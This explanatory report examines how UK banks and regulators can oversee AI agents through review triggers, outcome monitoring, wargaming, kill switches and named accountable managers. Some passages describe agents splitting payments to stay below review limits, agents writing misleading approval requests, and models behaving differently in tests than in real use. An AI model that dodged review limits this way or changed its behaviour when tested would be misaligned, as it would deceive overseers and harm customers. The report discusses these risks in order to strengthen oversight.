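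The ranking changes if the bank counts money instead of errors. Suppose the triggers pick out large payments, so that an error sent to review would cost £2,000 on average if approved, while an error that escapes review costs £20. The 160 unreviewed errors then cost £3,200 a day, and the 72 that reviewers wrongly approve cost £144,000. Halving the number of errors the triggers miss would save about £1,100 a day, while halving the number the reviewers miss would save £72,000, almost as much as halving the agent's errors. The bank therefore needs to know which errors cost it the most before it changes anything.

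The bank also needs to know how many errors its triggers miss, and measuring this takes a lot of staff time. With one error in every 490 unreviewed actions, staff would have to re-examine about 4,900 actions to find ten errors. At two minutes each, this would take one person more than 23 working days. Without a check like this, though, the bank would see only the errors its triggers caught and could easily conclude that the triggers were working well.

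### When the company sets its own triggers

The company that chooses what triggers a review also pays the reviewers. The FSB's June draft listed "resource effectiveness" among the factors a firm should consider when choosing a form of oversight. A bank with enough staff for 1,600 reviews a day could therefore raise the payment limit that triggers a review until only 1,600 actions a day qualified. The limit would then depend more on how many reviewers the bank employs than on the risk to its customers. This isn't necessarily dishonest, because reviewers can't protect customers if they have more cases than they can get through.

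A regulator would find it hard to set the limits instead. The bank knows which payments are normal for its customers, and a limit written into a rule would be difficult to change when the agent acquired a new tool. It would be more practical to require the bank to write down why it chose each trigger and let someone independent check the reasoning. The FSB's draft makes a useful start by assigning the monitoring of an AI system after launch to staff who didn't design or develop it. Those staff could also review the agent's actions just below each limit, where a badly chosen trigger would do most of its harm.

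The bank should be able to remove triggers as well as add them. Pan thinks the industry needs evidence on where human intervention catches serious problems, changes the proposed action, or adds delay without reducing risk. If reviewers approve every request of a certain kind for six months, the trigger may be pointless, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate such patterns. Planting a few errors among the requests would help show which explanation is right.

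### Splitting an action to stay below the limit

If an agent has to ask before making any payment above £5,000, it can still move £12,000 without asking by making three payments of £4,000. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid review. A supplier may have asked for instalments, or the agent may have learned to use smaller payments because they go through faster and its goal is to finish quickly.

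The bank can add up payments over time and stop the agent when the total to one recipient passes £5,000. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can pay £4,900 at 11:50 pm and another £4,900 at 12:10 am, so the bank should count payments over the previous 24 hours instead. It should also add up the payments all its agents make for the same customer. If an agent passes work to ten sub-agents, each with its own £5,000 limit, together they can move £50,000.

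Totals help less when the steps are of different kinds. The lending agent that closed a file over a missed 48-hour deadline never took a step that looked like refusing a loan, so a trigger for refusals would not have stopped it. A trigger on the result, such as any application closing without a loan, would have, but reviewing the whole history of a case takes longer than approving one step.

### When the agent writes the request

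When a trigger sends a case to a person, the agent often writes the description she reads. Suppose the savings agent requests approval with the message "Customer wants the best available rate. Transfer £12,000 to an account paying 4.6%." Every figure is accurate, but the message omits the customer's house deposit, due in March, because the agent hadn't identified it as relevant. A reviewer who sees only the message has no reason to doubt it.

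More detail from the agent may help. The FSB's draft suggests recording the agent's reasoning each time it makes a decision by itself, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including how the agent interpreted success. If the screen showed that the agent had defined success as the highest rate, the reviewer might wonder about access to the money. But she would have to think of the question herself, since the agent's account of its reasoning would contain the same misunderstanding.

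Information that the agent didn't write would be more useful to the reviewer. The bank's systems can supply the customer's original message, the new account's withdrawal terms and a record of which files the agent opened. If the message appears beside the terms, she can see "March" and "two years" on the same screen. For a transfer this large, she could also phone the customer and ask when they need the money.

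## Can monitoring, testing and stop mechanisms replace approval?

If an agent asks for approval only before its riskiest actions, nobody reviews its other actions in advance. A company can still check the results of many actions together, test how the agent behaves in unusual situations, and install controls that stop it. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June, Sarah Breeden (2026) said that firms probably can't count on a person to approve everything their agents do.

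Breeden, who co-chairs the AI Consortium for the Bank of England, argued that AI is improving ever faster and that agents can now chain actions on their own, so finance will probably become more autonomous, at greater scale and speed. A customer might tell an agent to "refill my fridge" and never see the individual purchases. Existing rules did not anticipate such agents, and she thinks more sophisticated governance may be necessary. She gave no evidence on how well reviewers perform, and her remark concerns approval of *all* actions, so it does not rule out requiring approval for some.

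Many firms already face this question. Very few have agents with broad autonomy, but Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of firms in the full 2026 survey had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy".

### Finding a harmful pattern after the fact

Outcome monitoring means checking the results of many decisions together instead of checking each decision before it takes effect. Suppose the bank's savings agent opens 2,000 accounts a day. About two of them (0.1%) are unsuitable because the customer will need her money before the account releases it. One night the bank installs a new version of the model, and the number of unsuitable accounts rises to 40 a day (2%).

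Each day, staff pick 5% of the new accounts at random and spend ten minutes on each, comparing what the customer asked for with what she got. Before the update, they found an unsuitable account about once every ten days. Since a single unsuitable account is not unusual, the bank investigates only if staff find five in a week. After the update, they find about two a day, so they reach five on about the third day. By then roughly 100 customers have an unsuitable account, and the number grows by 40 for every day the investigation takes.

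The result depends heavily on how many accounts the staff check. These are averages, and they assume that staff recognise every unsuitable account they look at:

| Share of new accounts checked | Staff hours a day | Days to find five unsuitable accounts | Customers affected by then |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 3 | 12.5 | 500 |
| 5% | 17 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 20% | 67 | 0.6 | 25 |
| 100% | 333 | 0.1 | 5 |

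The last column is five divided by the share checked. If staff overlook half of the unsuitable accounts in their sample, the number of customers affected doubles. A rarer fault doesn't change that number, but it takes longer to find. If 0.2% of accounts were unsuitable, staff checking 5% of accounts would need 25 days to find five, and they would struggle to distinguish those five from the two or three they would normally find in that time.

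The bank can find the fault sooner by also tracking totals, which takes almost no staff time. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 daily accounts normally lock money away for two years, and the faulty update raises this to 240. The normal number would usually vary by chance by no more than about 27, so software could flag the jump on the first day. About one in six of that day's two-year accounts would be unsuitable, so staff would find about five by checking only 30. But this works only if somebody has thought to count two-year accounts, and an attractive new interest rate could cause the same jump.

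Waiting for complaints would be much worse. A customer may not notice in October that she can't withdraw the house deposit she needs in March. If customers complained only when they needed their money, five months later, about 6,000 would have unsuitable accounts before the bank received a complaint.

The main objection to monitoring is that it finds harm only after it has happened. For savings accounts, the bank can repair much of the damage by releasing the money, as long as its records let it find the affected customers who weren't in the sample, but it can't rescue a house purchase that has already fallen through. Monitoring also does little about a mistake that happens only once, such as an agent misreading an unusual instruction and emptying a pension, because there is no pattern to find.

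If people approved all 2,000 accounts in advance, they could stop some bad ones from the first morning, but the work would take 333 staff hours a day instead of 17. Monitoring is therefore a good replacement for approval where mistakes tend to repeat and the bank can reverse them, but a poor one where a single mistake is ruinous.

### A regulator that watches many firms at once

A small bank may have too few customers to notice a pattern. Suppose 20 small banks use the same model, and each opens 100 accounts a day and checks five of them. After the faulty update, each bank finds an unsuitable account about every ten days and takes 50 days to find five. By then, 2,000 customers across the 20 banks have the wrong account. If the banks sent their results to a regulator as they found them, the regulator would have five cases within three days, when about 100 customers were affected.

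Many firms use the same model providers. In the 2026 survey, the three largest accounted for 54% of the provider relationships that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin. Mills warns that when a widely used model changes, each firm may notice only a signal too weak to prompt action.

His answer is an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which the FCA would use AI to monitor outcomes across firms in near real time. Its tools could combine complaints and prices from many firms, search trading data for signs of market abuse, and look for risks from firms depending on the same model. Firms would send structured data more continuously and file fewer periodic reports. AI agents could also sort firms' submissions, test their evidence against the FCA's expectations and draft requests for information.

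Mills would not let these agents act by themselves. On his scale of five roles, the FCA's staff could become approvers but not observers, so a human at the regulator would stay in the loop and decide whether to intervene in a firm. But if the software flagged 300 possible problems a day, a supervisor might start approving its draft letters without reading the evidence, which is a familiar problem with human approval.

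The proposal also depends on good data, which small firms may find hard to supply, so Mills suggests giving them longer transition periods or simpler systems. He adds that the FCA would have to choose its thresholds carefully so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage reasonable risk-taking. The FCA's board and executives will decide whether to adopt his recommendation.

### Using AI to check AI

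Both the bank and the regulator would probably use AI for some of this monitoring, and it might make the same mistakes as the agents it monitors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors and the AI monitor generally misses 10% of errors. If the monitor's weaknesses are unrelated to the agent's, it misses 100. But if both run on the same model, the monitor may be especially bad at recognising that model's errors. If it misses 60% of them, 600 get through. The bank might never discover this higher miss rate if it tested the monitor only on errors its staff had invented.

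This objection is serious but not decisive. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, an automated check stopped far more of the planted commands than the human testers did. AI can evidently be much better than tired people at stopping plainly dangerous actions. The savings agent's mistake is harder to catch, because a two-year account looks sensible to any monitor that has only the agent's note that the customer wants the best rate.

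Buying the monitor from a different supplier may help, though models from different suppliers can still share errors. It is probably more useful to show the monitor the customer's original message and the account's terms, as the bank should for a human reviewer. The bank should also continue to have people check some cases at random, partly to find out what the monitor misses.

### Testing before customers are affected

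Testing can find some faults before they harm customers. The bank could give the savings agent 1,000 invented customers and have staff check the account it chooses for each. If all 1,000 accounts are suitable, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.3%. But at 2,000 accounts a day, a 0.3% error rate would still mean six unsuitable accounts daily. The calculation also works only if the invented customers resemble the real ones, who may mention a house deposit in passing or misspell "March".

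Ordinary test cases are also a poor guide to how the agent would behave in a crisis. According to the Bank of England's minutes, members at the consortium's meeting in June 2026 suggested more testing through "wargaming" as an alternative to a human in the loop. A wargame simulates a crisis to find out how people and systems respond. Members wanted these exercises to anticipate bad outcomes, including how a system reacts to novel or unexpected data.

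The bank's wargame might start with a faulty data feed that lists a rival's savings rate as 45% instead of 4.5%. In the first round, the team sees whether the bank's agent flags the figure or starts moving customers' money. In the next, thousands of simulated customers' agents respond to the same figure by withdrawing their savings. Then the cloud service that runs the bank's agent fails, and staff have to decide what to do without the agent. After each round, the participants learn what the others did and respond.

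Members of the workshop on AI and financial contagion (the spread of trouble from one firm to another) preferred this approach to forecasting specific outcomes. They thought a proper test might need several firms to take part. This makes sense because a bank that runs the test alone has to guess how other firms' agents would behave.

The Bank of England has run such exercises before. Breeden described its multi-round simulations, which study how firms behave as they learn of each other's actions. In Project Logos, the Bank of England is now experimenting with simulated markets alongside Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. AI agents act as portfolio managers in these markets, Business Quarter reports. The researchers want to know which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many agents buy or sell the same thing at once.

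Wargaming can only partly replace approval, because it doesn't block any of an agent's actions in daily use, but it can show the bank where limits are missing. If the agent treated the 45% rate as real, the bank could block transfers based on any rate above 10% until a person confirmed the rate.

Breeden also cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. If an agent responds to signs that it is in a simulation, the bank may learn little from a good result about what the agent will do with real money. The bank can reduce this problem by running the new version alongside the old one on real requests, without letting the new one act, and comparing their choices. It could then release the new version to 1% of customers before everyone else. Like monitoring, this could still allow some customers to be harmed, but far fewer than a full release would.

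Testing also has to continue after launch. According to the Bank of England, the consortium's explainability workshop recommended testing both the whole system and its parts, because suppliers can update individual models independently. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers, Reuters) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wants more international cooperation to test new models before and after release. Such tests could reveal a model's general weaknesses, but each bank would still have to test the model with its own products and customers.

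### Four steps for handling a failure

A different workshop, on novel and high-impact uses of AI, proposed a method for handling failures in June. Its members had examined six themes and found similarities in how systems failed. They suggested four steps that any firm could follow, which the bank might apply to its savings agent like this:

1. **Identify** the type of failure. The agent ignores when the customer needs her money.
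2. **Detect** how it shows up in practice, using signals the firm can observe. The number of two-year accounts rises, and more customers ask to withdraw early.
3. **Diagnose** it with the minimum evidence necessary. Staff need the customer's message, the account's terms and the version of the model.
4. **Contain** it with controls chosen beforehand. The bank stops the agent from opening fixed-term accounts but lets it keep moving money between accounts that customers can use at any time.

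The order of the steps makes more sense as preparation than as a response to a live emergency, since a bank can hardly identify a failure before it has detected one. Working through them in advance, the bank might discover, for instance, that it doesn't record which version of the model opened each account. The method is less useful for failures that nobody imagined, although a control that halts all new accounts would contain many of those too.

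Firms can also prepare for failures that others have already had, which is why consortium members suggested more standardised reporting of AI incidents. According to Legal 500, the FCA has since confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Reports of near-misses are especially useful because the other 19 small banks could learn of a faulty update before it harmed their customers.

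### What trading algorithms show

Financial firms use software that acts far too fast for anyone to approve each action. In algorithmic trading, a program decides when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity, and sends the orders itself. Detailed EU rules on algorithmic trading have applied since January 2018, under MiFID II and Delegated Regulation 2017/589. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, though its regulators can now rewrite the UK version.

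Suppose an investment firm's program is buying shares that trade at about £5. *Pre-trade limits* check each order before it leaves the firm. If the program offers £50 a share by mistake, a price limit blocks the order. Other limits cover the value and volume of an order and the number of messages the program can send. If the program repeats the same strategy too many times, the system must disable the program until a designated employee turns it back on.

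While the program trades, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor it. The monitoring system must produce *real-time alerts* within five seconds of a relevant event. In an emergency, the firm must be able to use a *kill function*, which immediately cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it is connected to. Exchanges must also be able to halt trading (often called a circuit breaker) or restrict it when a price moves sharply.

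This is a good precedent for overseeing agents without approving everything they do. People set limits, watch for trouble, and decide when to restart a program that has been too active. A designated person must still give permission in advance, but only for exceptions, such as sending an order that the firm's limits have blocked.

However, the precedent comes from unusually suitable markets. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the same forum as Breeden's, the economist Tobias Adrian (2026) said that circuit breakers and kill switches have helped contain stress in highly liquid markets, where people can easily find a buyer or seller. They may be less effective in private or fragmented markets, where he worries that fast, automated trading will spread. Nobody can pause thousands of private deals the way an exchange can pause all trading in a share on its own system.

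In February 2026, some consortium members asked whether AI-driven markets really pose new risks compared with algorithmic trading. Others pointed to two differences, according to the Bank of England. AI's effects could differ in scale. Also, a traditional trading program is deterministic, so it always produces the same output from the same input, but an AI agent may not. A firm that tests a traditional program on yesterday's prices learns what the program would have done yesterday. The firm would have to run the same test many times on an agent, and would still learn only how often the agent made each choice.

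Agents also do a wider range of things than trading software. Software can block an order to buy a £5 share for £50 because that price is obviously wrong, whatever the firm's reason for buying. No similar limit can be set for whether a two-year account suits a particular customer. Stopping an agent is also harder. Cancelling an unexecuted order leaves the firm in roughly the same position as before, but an agent stopped halfway through a task may have closed a customer's old account without opening the new one, so a kill switch for agents needs a plan for unfinished work.

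### When stopping the agent causes harm

A stop mechanism has to act quickly enough to limit harm. Consortium members said in February that agents may shorten the time between decisions so much that kill switches and circuit breakers struggle to keep up. Suppose a faulty agent sends 20 payments of £200 every second. If an alert takes five seconds and an employee needs another minute to respond, the agent sends 1,300 payments, worth £260,000. An automatic limit of 100 payments would cap the total at £20,000. At that speed, software has to stop the agent, and people can then decide what to do next.

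But stopping a system can itself do damage. Some members worried that a kill switch could shut off a faulty system but also impede payments across the financial system. Even at one bank, if an agent handles 10,000 payments an hour and sends 1% of them to the wrong account, switching it off for three hours prevents 300 wrong payments but delays 29,700 correct ones, some of which will be wages or rent.

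This objection is a reason to build several smaller switches instead of one large one. The bank might stop payments to new recipients only, lower the limit on each payment, or require a person's approval until it has found the fault. Members of the workshop on novel uses thought predefined circuit breakers could be appropriate for certain higher-risk systems. Defining them in advance is important because an employee responding to an alarm shouldn't have to work out which payments the country can do without.

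The bank also needs something to take over the agent's work when it switches the agent off. Breeden asked, in connection with cyber attacks, whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions. The same arrangements would make a kill switch safer to use. Many firms are poorly prepared for this. According to Lewis Silkin, only a minority of respondents to the 2026 survey had tested their plans for leaving an AI or cloud provider. If the bank has also dismissed the people who used to handle payments, it may be unwilling to stop the agent at all.

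A firm's own stop switch can't prevent every danger, because some come from agents that are working properly. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned in November 2026 that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each system does what its owner intended. An alarm that detects errors would therefore not go off if savings suddenly rushed out of one bank.

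Breeden said the Bank could use its simulations to study whether a meltdown caused by faulty AI would call for a brake on the whole market, which would slow or halt trading much as a circuit breaker does on one exchange. She also suggested exploring whether designers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives. Both were questions to study rather than proposals, and she noted that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

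A market-wide stop would be hard to design. Somebody would need to see what many firms' agents were doing, decide that it was dangerous and have the authority to halt it, all within minutes. A halt might also frighten people. Investors are used to being unable to sell shares for an hour, but savers who can't withdraw their money may reasonably fear that the bank has failed, and they would probably rush to withdraw it as soon as the halt ended.

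Customers' own agents are even harder to stop. A consortium member suggested in June that agents which actively drive customers' behaviour would need stronger controls, including kill switches. A bank can't switch off software that belongs to somebody else, but it can block that software's access. Some financial institutions have already restricted third-party automated access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter. These restrictions protect the bank but also block agents that serve their owners well.

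Restarting an agent needs as much care as stopping it. The longer the savings agent is off, the longer customers wait and the more reason managers have to turn it back on. The rule for trading programs that repeat themselves leaves the restart to a designated person, and it would be sensible for the bank to copy it. That person should see evidence that the fault is gone, such as a sample of new test accounts, before the agent opens accounts for customers again.

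## Can a named accountable person take the place of a reviewer?

When a bank uses an AI agent, someone there has to set the agent's limits, pay for monitoring and decide when to switch it back on after a failure. Some regulators think holding someone responsible for these decisions matters more than having a person check every output. UK financial firms already work under rules like this, called the Senior Managers Regime. The regime gives a named manager a strong reason to keep an AI agent under control, but the manager still needs other people and tools to find the agent's mistakes.

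### Responsibility for the whole process

In May 2026 the trade news site Risk.net reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. The officials want financial institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have done before using the technology.

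Suppose customers send a bank 1,000 complaints a week. An AI sorts the messages and drafts the replies, and an employee reads every draft before it goes out. One week the AI wrongly labels 30 complaints as general feedback, so it drafts no reply to them. The employee could check all 970 drafts perfectly and never learn about the 30 missed complaints. A manager responsible for complaints as a whole has a reason to ask what happened to the messages that got no reply.

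The officials' argument is strong for errors like this one, which the reviewer never sees. It is weaker if the AI offers one customer £90 when the bank owes her £900. A manager who watches totals would probably miss that, but the employee reading the draft might catch it.

The rules that name a responsible person may also need improving. Breeden's June remark about more sophisticated governance also covered "accountability frameworks", according to CNA's *Agentic AI may require regulatory reform, BOE’s Breeden says*.

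### How the Senior Managers Regime works

Under the regime Mills describes, a financial firm must divide responsibility for the key areas of its business among named senior managers. The firm applies to the FCA to approve each manager, and a Statement of Responsibilities sets out what she is accountable for. The regulator can enforce conduct rules against her personally. She must take "reasonable steps" to prevent the firm from breaking regulatory rules in her area.

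She isn't automatically at fault when something goes wrong. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for managing the activity concerned, and that she didn't take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. If it succeeds, it can fine her and, in serious cases, ban her from working in the industry.

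Mills thinks personal accountability could be especially useful if firms race to adopt AI, because a firm may treat a possible fine as a cost of growing quickly. Suppose an early launch would earn a bank £10 million, and the bank puts the chance of a £20 million fine at one in five. The expected fine is £4 million, so the launch looks profitable. But the director who has to approve it may be less keen if she could lose her career over it.

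Fear of blame can also produce bad oversight. A nervous director might hire 32 people to approve the agent's 80,000 daily actions at ten seconds each, because having a human in the loop looks like a reasonable step. This would strengthen her defence but might make her customers hardly any safer.

### One faulty update at two banks

Suppose two banks use the same savings agent, and each has a director who is the senior manager responsible for it. The provider sends both banks the faulty update that makes the agent open 40 unsuitable accounts a day. On the third day, staff checking a sample raise an alarm.

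At the first bank, the director decided months earlier that such an alarm should stop the agent from opening fixed-term accounts. A designated employee stops the agent that afternoon, when about 120 customers have the wrong account. The bank then finds these customers and releases their money.

At the second bank, the alarm goes to a shared inbox. The product team assumes the risk team is dealing with it, and the agent keeps running until the fifteenth day. By then about 600 customers have the wrong account, including 480 who got it after staff found the fault.

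Both banks may have breached the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. But only the second director has a serious problem under the reasonable steps test, because she had no working way to stop a fault that her staff had noticed. The first director could have a good defence even though 120 customers got the wrong account.

Although the regulator has to prove its case, a director who relies on that alone is taking a risk. She will want records from before the failure. These are illustrations of what might help, not a list from any regulator:

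| What investigators might ask | A useful record | A much less useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Did she understand the agent? | Notes of a meeting where she asked how it handles a customer who needs her money by a certain date | A certificate from a general course on AI |
| Did the bank test the update? | Results from the bank's own test customers, dated before the release | The provider's statement that the new model is more accurate |
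| Could staff stop the agent? | The name of the person on duty, and the results of a rehearsal | A policy that staff should raise concerns |
| Did she know how it was performing? | Weekly figures on unsuitable accounts, with her questions about them | Weekly figures on how many accounts it opened |

It is unclear how much of this a regulator would demand. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* noted, before the FCA published its October paper on AI, that no enforcement case had set a precedent for AI.

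Ordinary software provides a useful precedent, though. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620. TSB had moved to a new computer system in 2018, and many customers couldn't use their accounts afterwards. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly managed and supervised the supplier that did much of the work. A regulator could easily apply the same reasoning to a director who left an AI provider unsupervised.

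### What Parliament asked the FCA to explain

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a committee of MPs, asked the FCA to be clearer about what it expects of senior managers and criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach (*Artificial intelligence in financial services*, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted guidance by the end of the year on how much managers need to understand the systems they oversee. A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* describes the request as one about the level of assurance expected from managers.

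Understanding how an AI agent works is different from having evidence that it works well. A director might know little about language models but have excellent evidence, from thousands of test customers, that her agent opens suitable accounts. She would probably serve the bank's customers better than a director who can explain the model very well but doesn't know how often it gets accounts wrong. The FCA would therefore do more good by explaining how much evidence a manager needs than how much computer science.

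David Geale of the FCA had already said that individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers, according to Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026). Aveni complained in June that the FCA had not yet told these individuals what that responsibility requires of them. Aveni sells AI to financial firms and gains from their worry about compliance, but the complaint was fair at the time.

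HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that others objected to the responsibility itself, arguing that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand. The FCA replied that it is reasonable to expect some comprehension from a senior manager. That seems right, since otherwise a firm could reduce its managers' responsibility by choosing software that nobody there understood.

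### What the FCA's October paper adds

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in firms' use of AI. It had promised them in March in response to the committee, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA's paper contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. The regulator plans to update it as the technology changes.

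Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that, for the FCA, a senior manager doesn't need to be an expert in a model's technical detail, but she must know enough to oversee and challenge its use in her area. The FCA also considers it good practice for her to own the risks from the design stage. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* adds that she should seek information and expertise where she needs them. The savings director could therefore ask an engineer to explain the test results, but she shouldn't approve the launch if she can't follow the explanation.

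The FCA wants human oversight to be "meaningful" and not a box-ticking exercise, National Law Review reports. It regards a human in the loop as an important protection, but according to Mondaq it warns firms not to rely too heavily on a person stepping in to prevent bad outcomes. If people keep having to step in, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses it. For example, if reviewers stop 30 unsuitable accounts every day, the director should find out why the agent keeps choosing those accounts.

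Some of the poor practice the FCA found resembles the second bank's. Firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, and when risks emerged, staff had no clear route for escalating them or challenging decisions. Adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The Paypers reports that the FCA also thinks many firms still invest too little in governance. This suggests that the regime's threat of personal penalties hasn't been enough to make them prepare.

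The FCA answers the committee's question about assurance less definitely. It says no single approach suits every firm, and a director reading its examples still wouldn't know whether to test the agent on 1,000 customers or 10,000. A fixed number would be a mistake, because an agent that answers questions about opening hours needs far less testing than one that locks up people's savings. But the FCA could publish worked cases showing how much evidence it found convincing for a particular use, and why.

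Its November guidance on agentic AI is a little more specific, saying that firms must be able to show they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress (The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*). The first bank's director could cite her stop rule as a real-time control, but she would need something more for a night when thousands of customers tried to move their savings.

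### Whether the regime itself should change

Mills would keep the regime and have the FCA explain how it applies to more autonomous AI. He expects that once people merely observe what AI does, accountability will remain clear on paper but become "harder to exercise", and firms will struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

Mills therefore recommends that the FCA track how firms move towards greater autonomy and clarify what reasonable steps involve. Firms should be able to show that their controls work, through testing that continues after launch and checks that detect when a system goes outside its expected bounds. If supervisors find that this isn't enough, the FCA should assess whether to adapt the rules. In October the FCA said it was already building six of his seven priority recommendations, including this one, into its work.

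No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change. This is some evidence for keeping the model, because firms know the regime well, but they also have a reason to prefer it, since a replacement might be stricter. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023) reported that respondents held much the same view of existing governance rules, before firms had much experience with agents. Firms also find accountability difficult in practice. Legal 500 reports that in November 2026 UK Finance listed strengthening accountability as one of six main challenges in governing AI.

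Mills also considers how technology could make the manager's job easier. Future models may be less opaque than today's, and better assurance tools could let her check a system, including parts from another company, before and after launch. Until such tools exist, a director who can't get good evidence about an agent may have to give it less to do.

### A reason to control the agent, and the means

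The second bank's director had as much reason to prevent harm as the first bank's director, but had no alarm that led to action. Model risk rules are one way to give directors the means to prevent harm. They require a bank to check its models on the assumption that they can be wrong in costly ways.

In the UK, the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA expects these banks to list their models and rank them by risk. People who didn't develop a model should validate it, and a senior manager should have overall responsibility for managing model risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the statement as a live expectation "with enforcement bite".

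An inventory and independent checks would let the savings director find out which model her agent uses, who last tested it and what they found. But because the inventory lists models rather than agents, a bank that used one model both to open savings accounts and to answer complaints might have a single entry for two systems with very different powers. She would also want to know what each agent can do, who is responsible for it and who can switch it off. Mondaq advises firms to map where they use AI, including where their suppliers depend on it, which would be a sensible start.

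Another weakness is that checking a model at a single point in time doesn't deal well with models that drift or behave in unexpected ways, as Mills notes. The faulty savings agent had presumably passed its checks before the provider replaced its model. According to Legal 500, firms in the 2026 survey more commonly reported controls on data risks before deployment than ongoing monitoring and review. A manager at a firm without ongoing monitoring may have good evidence about the system she launched but much less about the one her customers now use.

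The accountable person also needs colleagues who can disagree with her. According to Mondaq, the FCA expects compliance, risk and internal audit staff to have the expertise to challenge how a firm uses AI, and the authority to intervene. One firm in the FCA's examples set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment. Such a panel could stop a bad idea early, but it wouldn't notice faults introduced by later updates.

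One could reply that managers have always answered for work they can't check. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation", but that delegation is old. So is the risk that whoever does the work will pursue different goals from the person who delegated it. Hall stressed governance, transparency and accountability, and didn't call for new regulations.

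Hall's comparison supports the case against approving every action. A director of savings isn't expected to read every letter that her 500 employees send. But those employees have their own reasons to be careful. A cashier who gives bad advice may lose her job, and she can tell her manager that a sales target is pushing her to give it. An AI agent has no job to lose, and as Mills notes, the Law Commission has confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. When an agent replaces a team, the director loses the people who might have shared the responsibility and warned her.

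### Answering for a system from another company

A director often has to rely on a provider whose model she can't inspect. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms in the full 2026 survey relied on the vendor's assurances and contractual arrangements for third-party systems that were highly material to their business. This doesn't reduce her responsibility, and National Law Review reports that the FCA criticised firms that accepted vendors' assurances without testing them.

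This is fairer than it sounds, because she can learn a lot without seeing inside the model. By testing the agent with invented customers, she can soon find out whether it ignores the date when they need their money. She can also ask for contractual notice of updates, keep the agent away from fixed-term accounts, or choose a different provider.

She can't easily learn why the agent fails or whether the next version will fail differently. She may also have less choice than the rules assume. In one of the FCA's examples, a firm had built a product around a single model and had to redesign the product when the model was retired. If only two or three providers offer a good enough model and none will explain how theirs was trained, switching won't give her that information either. Her only remaining option may be not to use the agent for that job, which is reasonable only if her employer will let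 her refuse.

### The person who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies the social effects of automation, describes how people may blame an automated system's failure on a human who had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

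A clerk who approves an action every ten seconds is an obvious person to name as accountable. If she approves a transfer that empties a customer's pension, the log will show that she approved it, but perhaps not that her employer gave her only ten seconds to decide or that the agent's summary left out the warning signs.

Here a named senior manager can be better than a human in the loop, because she is much closer to the decisions that made the clerk's job impossible. She can hire more reviewers, change the screen or withdraw the agent, so if the regulator asks about reasonable steps, it will be asking someone who could have taken them.

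But the savings director can end up in the crumple zone too. Suppose the technology director chose the provider, the board refused to pay for monitoring, and the savings director's Statement of Responsibilities still covers the agent. The reasonable steps test gives her some protection, because it depends on what a person in her position could have done. Her written request for more monitoring, with the board's refusal, would help her case but not the customers. Mills recognises the related danger that a regulator may be unable to identify who was in fact responsible for an AI system's decision.

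Before the agent goes live, a bank could check whether the director can delay the launch, see the test results and stop the agent without anyone else's permission. If she can't, naming her as the accountable person mostly determines who gets blamed.

### Firms outside the regime

Hospitals, recruiters and shops can name someone responsible for each AI system, but they can't copy the regime by themselves, because it depends on a regulator that approves the manager, knows what she is responsible for and can penalise her personally. A recruiter's "head of responsible AI" might answer to no such regulator and have no power to overrule the sales director. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people with authority, but it places that duty on the organisation.

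Medicine, unlike finance, places strong personal accountability on the doctor, who can lose her licence over a reckless prescription. But she may have had no say in which software the hospital bought, how it tested the software or how many patients she sees in an hour. The executive who made those choices may not hold a licence. A hospital that wanted to borrow from finance could start by recording which executive is responsible for each system and giving that executive the power to withdraw it.

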